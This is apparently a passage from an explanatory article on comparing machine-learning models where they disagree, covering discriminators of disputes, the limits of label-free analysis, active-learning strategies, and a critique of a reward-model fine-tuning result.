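The discriminator can use features that neither model was trained on. For example, someone comparing two spam filters could include the number of capitalised words in each email, even if neither filter counts them.

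Wang and colleagues applied this to models that check whether a merchant really is a restaurant, using two and a half years of card transactions.

| Models | What the discriminators showed |
|---|---|
| XGBoost and a recurrent network (which reads transactions in sequence) | The recurrent network catches active restaurants that XGBoost misses, and XGBoost catches less active ones |
| Recurrent network and a graph network (which also uses links between merchants with shared customers) | The graph network catches restaurants linked to many different kinds of merchant |
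| Convolutional network and recurrent network | The recurrent network catches more of the less active restaurants and raises fewer false alarms about less active merchants |

The third result is the most useful for choosing a model, because for less active merchants the recurrent network is better on both counts. The result from data on online advertisement clicks was less helpful, because on websites with high click rates a recurrent network caught more clicks than a tree-based model but also raised more false alarms. The network seems to score all visits to such sites higher, whether or not the person clicks.

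Eight machine-learning experts, four of whom co-wrote the paper, took part in the case studies. They thought the findings made sense, but the studies didn't test whether acting on those findings leads to better choices of model.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the selected features help to combine two click models. They measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen click gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-click. On a later day's data, the two models had AUCs of 0.739 and 0.740, and combinations that used 15 selected features reached 0.745 to 0.747. They didn't test a plain combination of the two models or one with randomly chosen features, so the gain may have little to do with learning from disagreement.

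### What a dispute shows without a label

Without labels, one can still count the disputes, train a discriminator to describe them, and estimate how many customers a switch of models would affect. The two models' error rates must add up to at least the disagreement rate, so at least one model's error rate must be at least half of it. For the FICO models, this guarantees only that one model has an error rate of at least 2.75%, while the actual rates are 28% and 30%.

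Predictions alone can't show which model is wrong. If the true label of every disputed applicant were reversed, both models' predictions would stay the same, but logistic regression would be right wherever XGBoost had been. A method that uses only the predictions must give the same answer in both situations, so it is wrong in one of them. Adding a third model and taking the majority vote helps only if the models don't make the same mistakes.

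In the click example, the discriminators for correct flags and for false alarms gave the same pattern. Without the true labels, nobody could tell whether high scores for popular websites were an advantage or a fault.

### Choosing cases to learn from

In active learning, an algorithm chooses which cases people should label for its training set. Uncertainty sampling picks prediction-risky cases. A common version, margin sampling, picks the unlabelled cases with the smallest difference between the two highest class probabilities, as *Active In-Context Learning for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) defines it. Query by committee picks model-contrastive cases. It trains several models and picks the cases on which they disagree most, as *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) describes.

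Both need far fewer labels than random sampling in a simple example. Suppose inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the label changes from negative to positive at an unknown threshold. Uncertainty sampling first queries the midpoint, 0.5. If the label is positive, the threshold must be lower, so the next query is 0.25. If that label is negative, the next query is 0.375. As in Baum and Lang's search between two digits, each label halves the interval that could contain the threshold, so ten labels shrink it to about 0.001. With ten randomly chosen inputs, the interval would still be about 0.18 wide on average, and it would take about 2,000 to reach 0.001.

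If a committee consists of many possible thresholds spread evenly over the interval, they split most evenly at the midpoint, so querying the point of greatest disagreement is the same as bisection. With only two randomly chosen thresholds, querying the point halfway between them leaves 58% of the interval on average instead of 50%.

This speed depends on error-free labels. If 52% of applicants near the boundary repay their loans, each label is nearly random, and a misleading one can make the learner discard the half of the interval that contains the threshold. The learner also has to find a real case, or construct a recognisable one, at every point it queries.

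### Does it beat random labelling?

The gains on real data are much smaller. *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (2025) reports that, with the full labelling budget, margin sampling reached an accuracy of 63.4% and random labelling reached 61.9%. Margin sampling nearly matched random labelling's result with a quarter fewer labels, reaching 61.8%. BALD, which measures disagreement among several versions of a model, reached 62.8%. Coreset, which selects cases to cover the input space, did better than both margin sampling and BALD, with 64.0%.

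*Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) reports that using uncertainty to choose which cases to label beat random choice in most settings on six tabular regression datasets. The experiments started with about 200 labelled cases and drew each new one from the unlabelled cases with a probability proportional to the exponential of its uncertainty. This is the Gibbs distribution used to generate inputs, restricted to real cases.

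*probly* (2026) found much less benefit from sophisticated methods. On its tabular datasets, no method beat an ordinary model with margin sampling, and most didn't beat one with random sampling. The best of the other methods adjusted the predicted probabilities, which captures uncertainty due to class overlap but not missing data. The paper suggests that class overlap is highest near decision boundaries and that labels there are useful. If so, a prediction-risky case can be worth labelling even where training coverage is good.

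*k-Volume* (2026) compares strategies for choosing cases to label across several kinds of model, including logistic regression, an SVM and a random forest. Each run starts with 10 labels and adds 10 at a time up to 500. The paper reports that its own strategy strongly outperforms established ones, including choosing high-entropy cases, on real tabular data. This is weak evidence about whether kernel machines or tree ensembles gain more from uncertain cases than linear models do, because the developers are evaluating their own method and the main plots show logistic regression and a neural network.

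### Retraining on disputed cases

Luo and colleagues also fine-tuned a reward model on 4,500 pairs of answers over which reward models strongly disagreed, using the judge's verdicts as labels.

| RewardBench 2 category | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 0.534 | 0.545 |
| Focus | 0.642 | 0.588 |
| Maths | 0.516 | 0.561 |
| Precise instruction following | 0.366 | 0.381 |
| Safety | 0.780 | 0.764 |
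| Ties | 0.570 | 0.641 |
| Overall, as published | 0.568 | 0.599 |

The published gain of 3.1 points appears too high. The overall score before fine-tuning is the plain average of the six categories, but the six scores after fine-tuning average 0.580, not the reported 0.599. On that basis the gain is 1.2 points, and almost all of it comes from ties. The experiment also has no control trained on 4,500 randomly chosen pairs, so even this gain may come from more labelled data rather than from choosing disputed cases.

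Training on fragile inputs can also backfire, as Kantchelian and colleagues' adversarial boosting did for most of the distances they measured.

### A biased training set

If a model is trained only on labels for cases it is uncertain about, its confident errors may never be corrected. Suppose the label in the threshold example is positive above 0.6 and also between 0.1 and 0.2. Starting from a negative case at 0 and a positive one at 1, the halving search tests 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 and so on, and never goes below 0.5. It mislabels a tenth of all inputs no matter how many labels it gets. A hundred randomly chosen inputs would include about ten from the missed region, and a decision tree trained on their labels could find it.

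*Active In-Context Learning for Tabular Foundation Models* also describes a hybrid strategy that filters for uncertain cases, groups them and requests a label for one case near the centre of each group. This avoids labelling many near-identical cases, but the filter can still exclude regions where the model is confident and wrong. Reserving part of the labelling budget for randomly chosen cases is a simple safeguard.

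Selecting cases by their features alone changes how much each part of the input space counts in training, but not how likely each label is for a given input. A linear model that can't match the true pattern will fit the disputed region more closely and may fit ordinary cases less well. Cases selected for one model may also be less useful for another with a different decision boundary.

The selected cases make a misleading test set too. XGBoost's accuracy would be 62% and logistic regression's 38% if they were measured only on the FICO applicants where the two models disagree, although they are only 1.3 points apart on the whole test set.

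### Collecting data where guided sampling finds disputes

Kıral and colleagues suggest collecting new data in the regions where their sampler finds disagreement, but they didn't retrain a model on such data. The active-learning experiments above don't test this proposal, because their cases were chosen from pools of real ones. A generated applicant has no true label, so a lender would have to describe the region of disagreement, find real applicants in it and wait to see whether they repay. If the region contains 1% of applicants, finding 200 applicants in it means screening about 20,000.

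A fair test would label equal numbers of cases from that region, cases chosen by margin sampling and cases chosen at random, then retrain each model family on each set. It would also measure accuracy both within the region and on a random test set. Even perfect predictions for 1% of applicants can raise overall accuracy by at most one percentage point, so a real improvement in the region could fail to show up in the overall figure.
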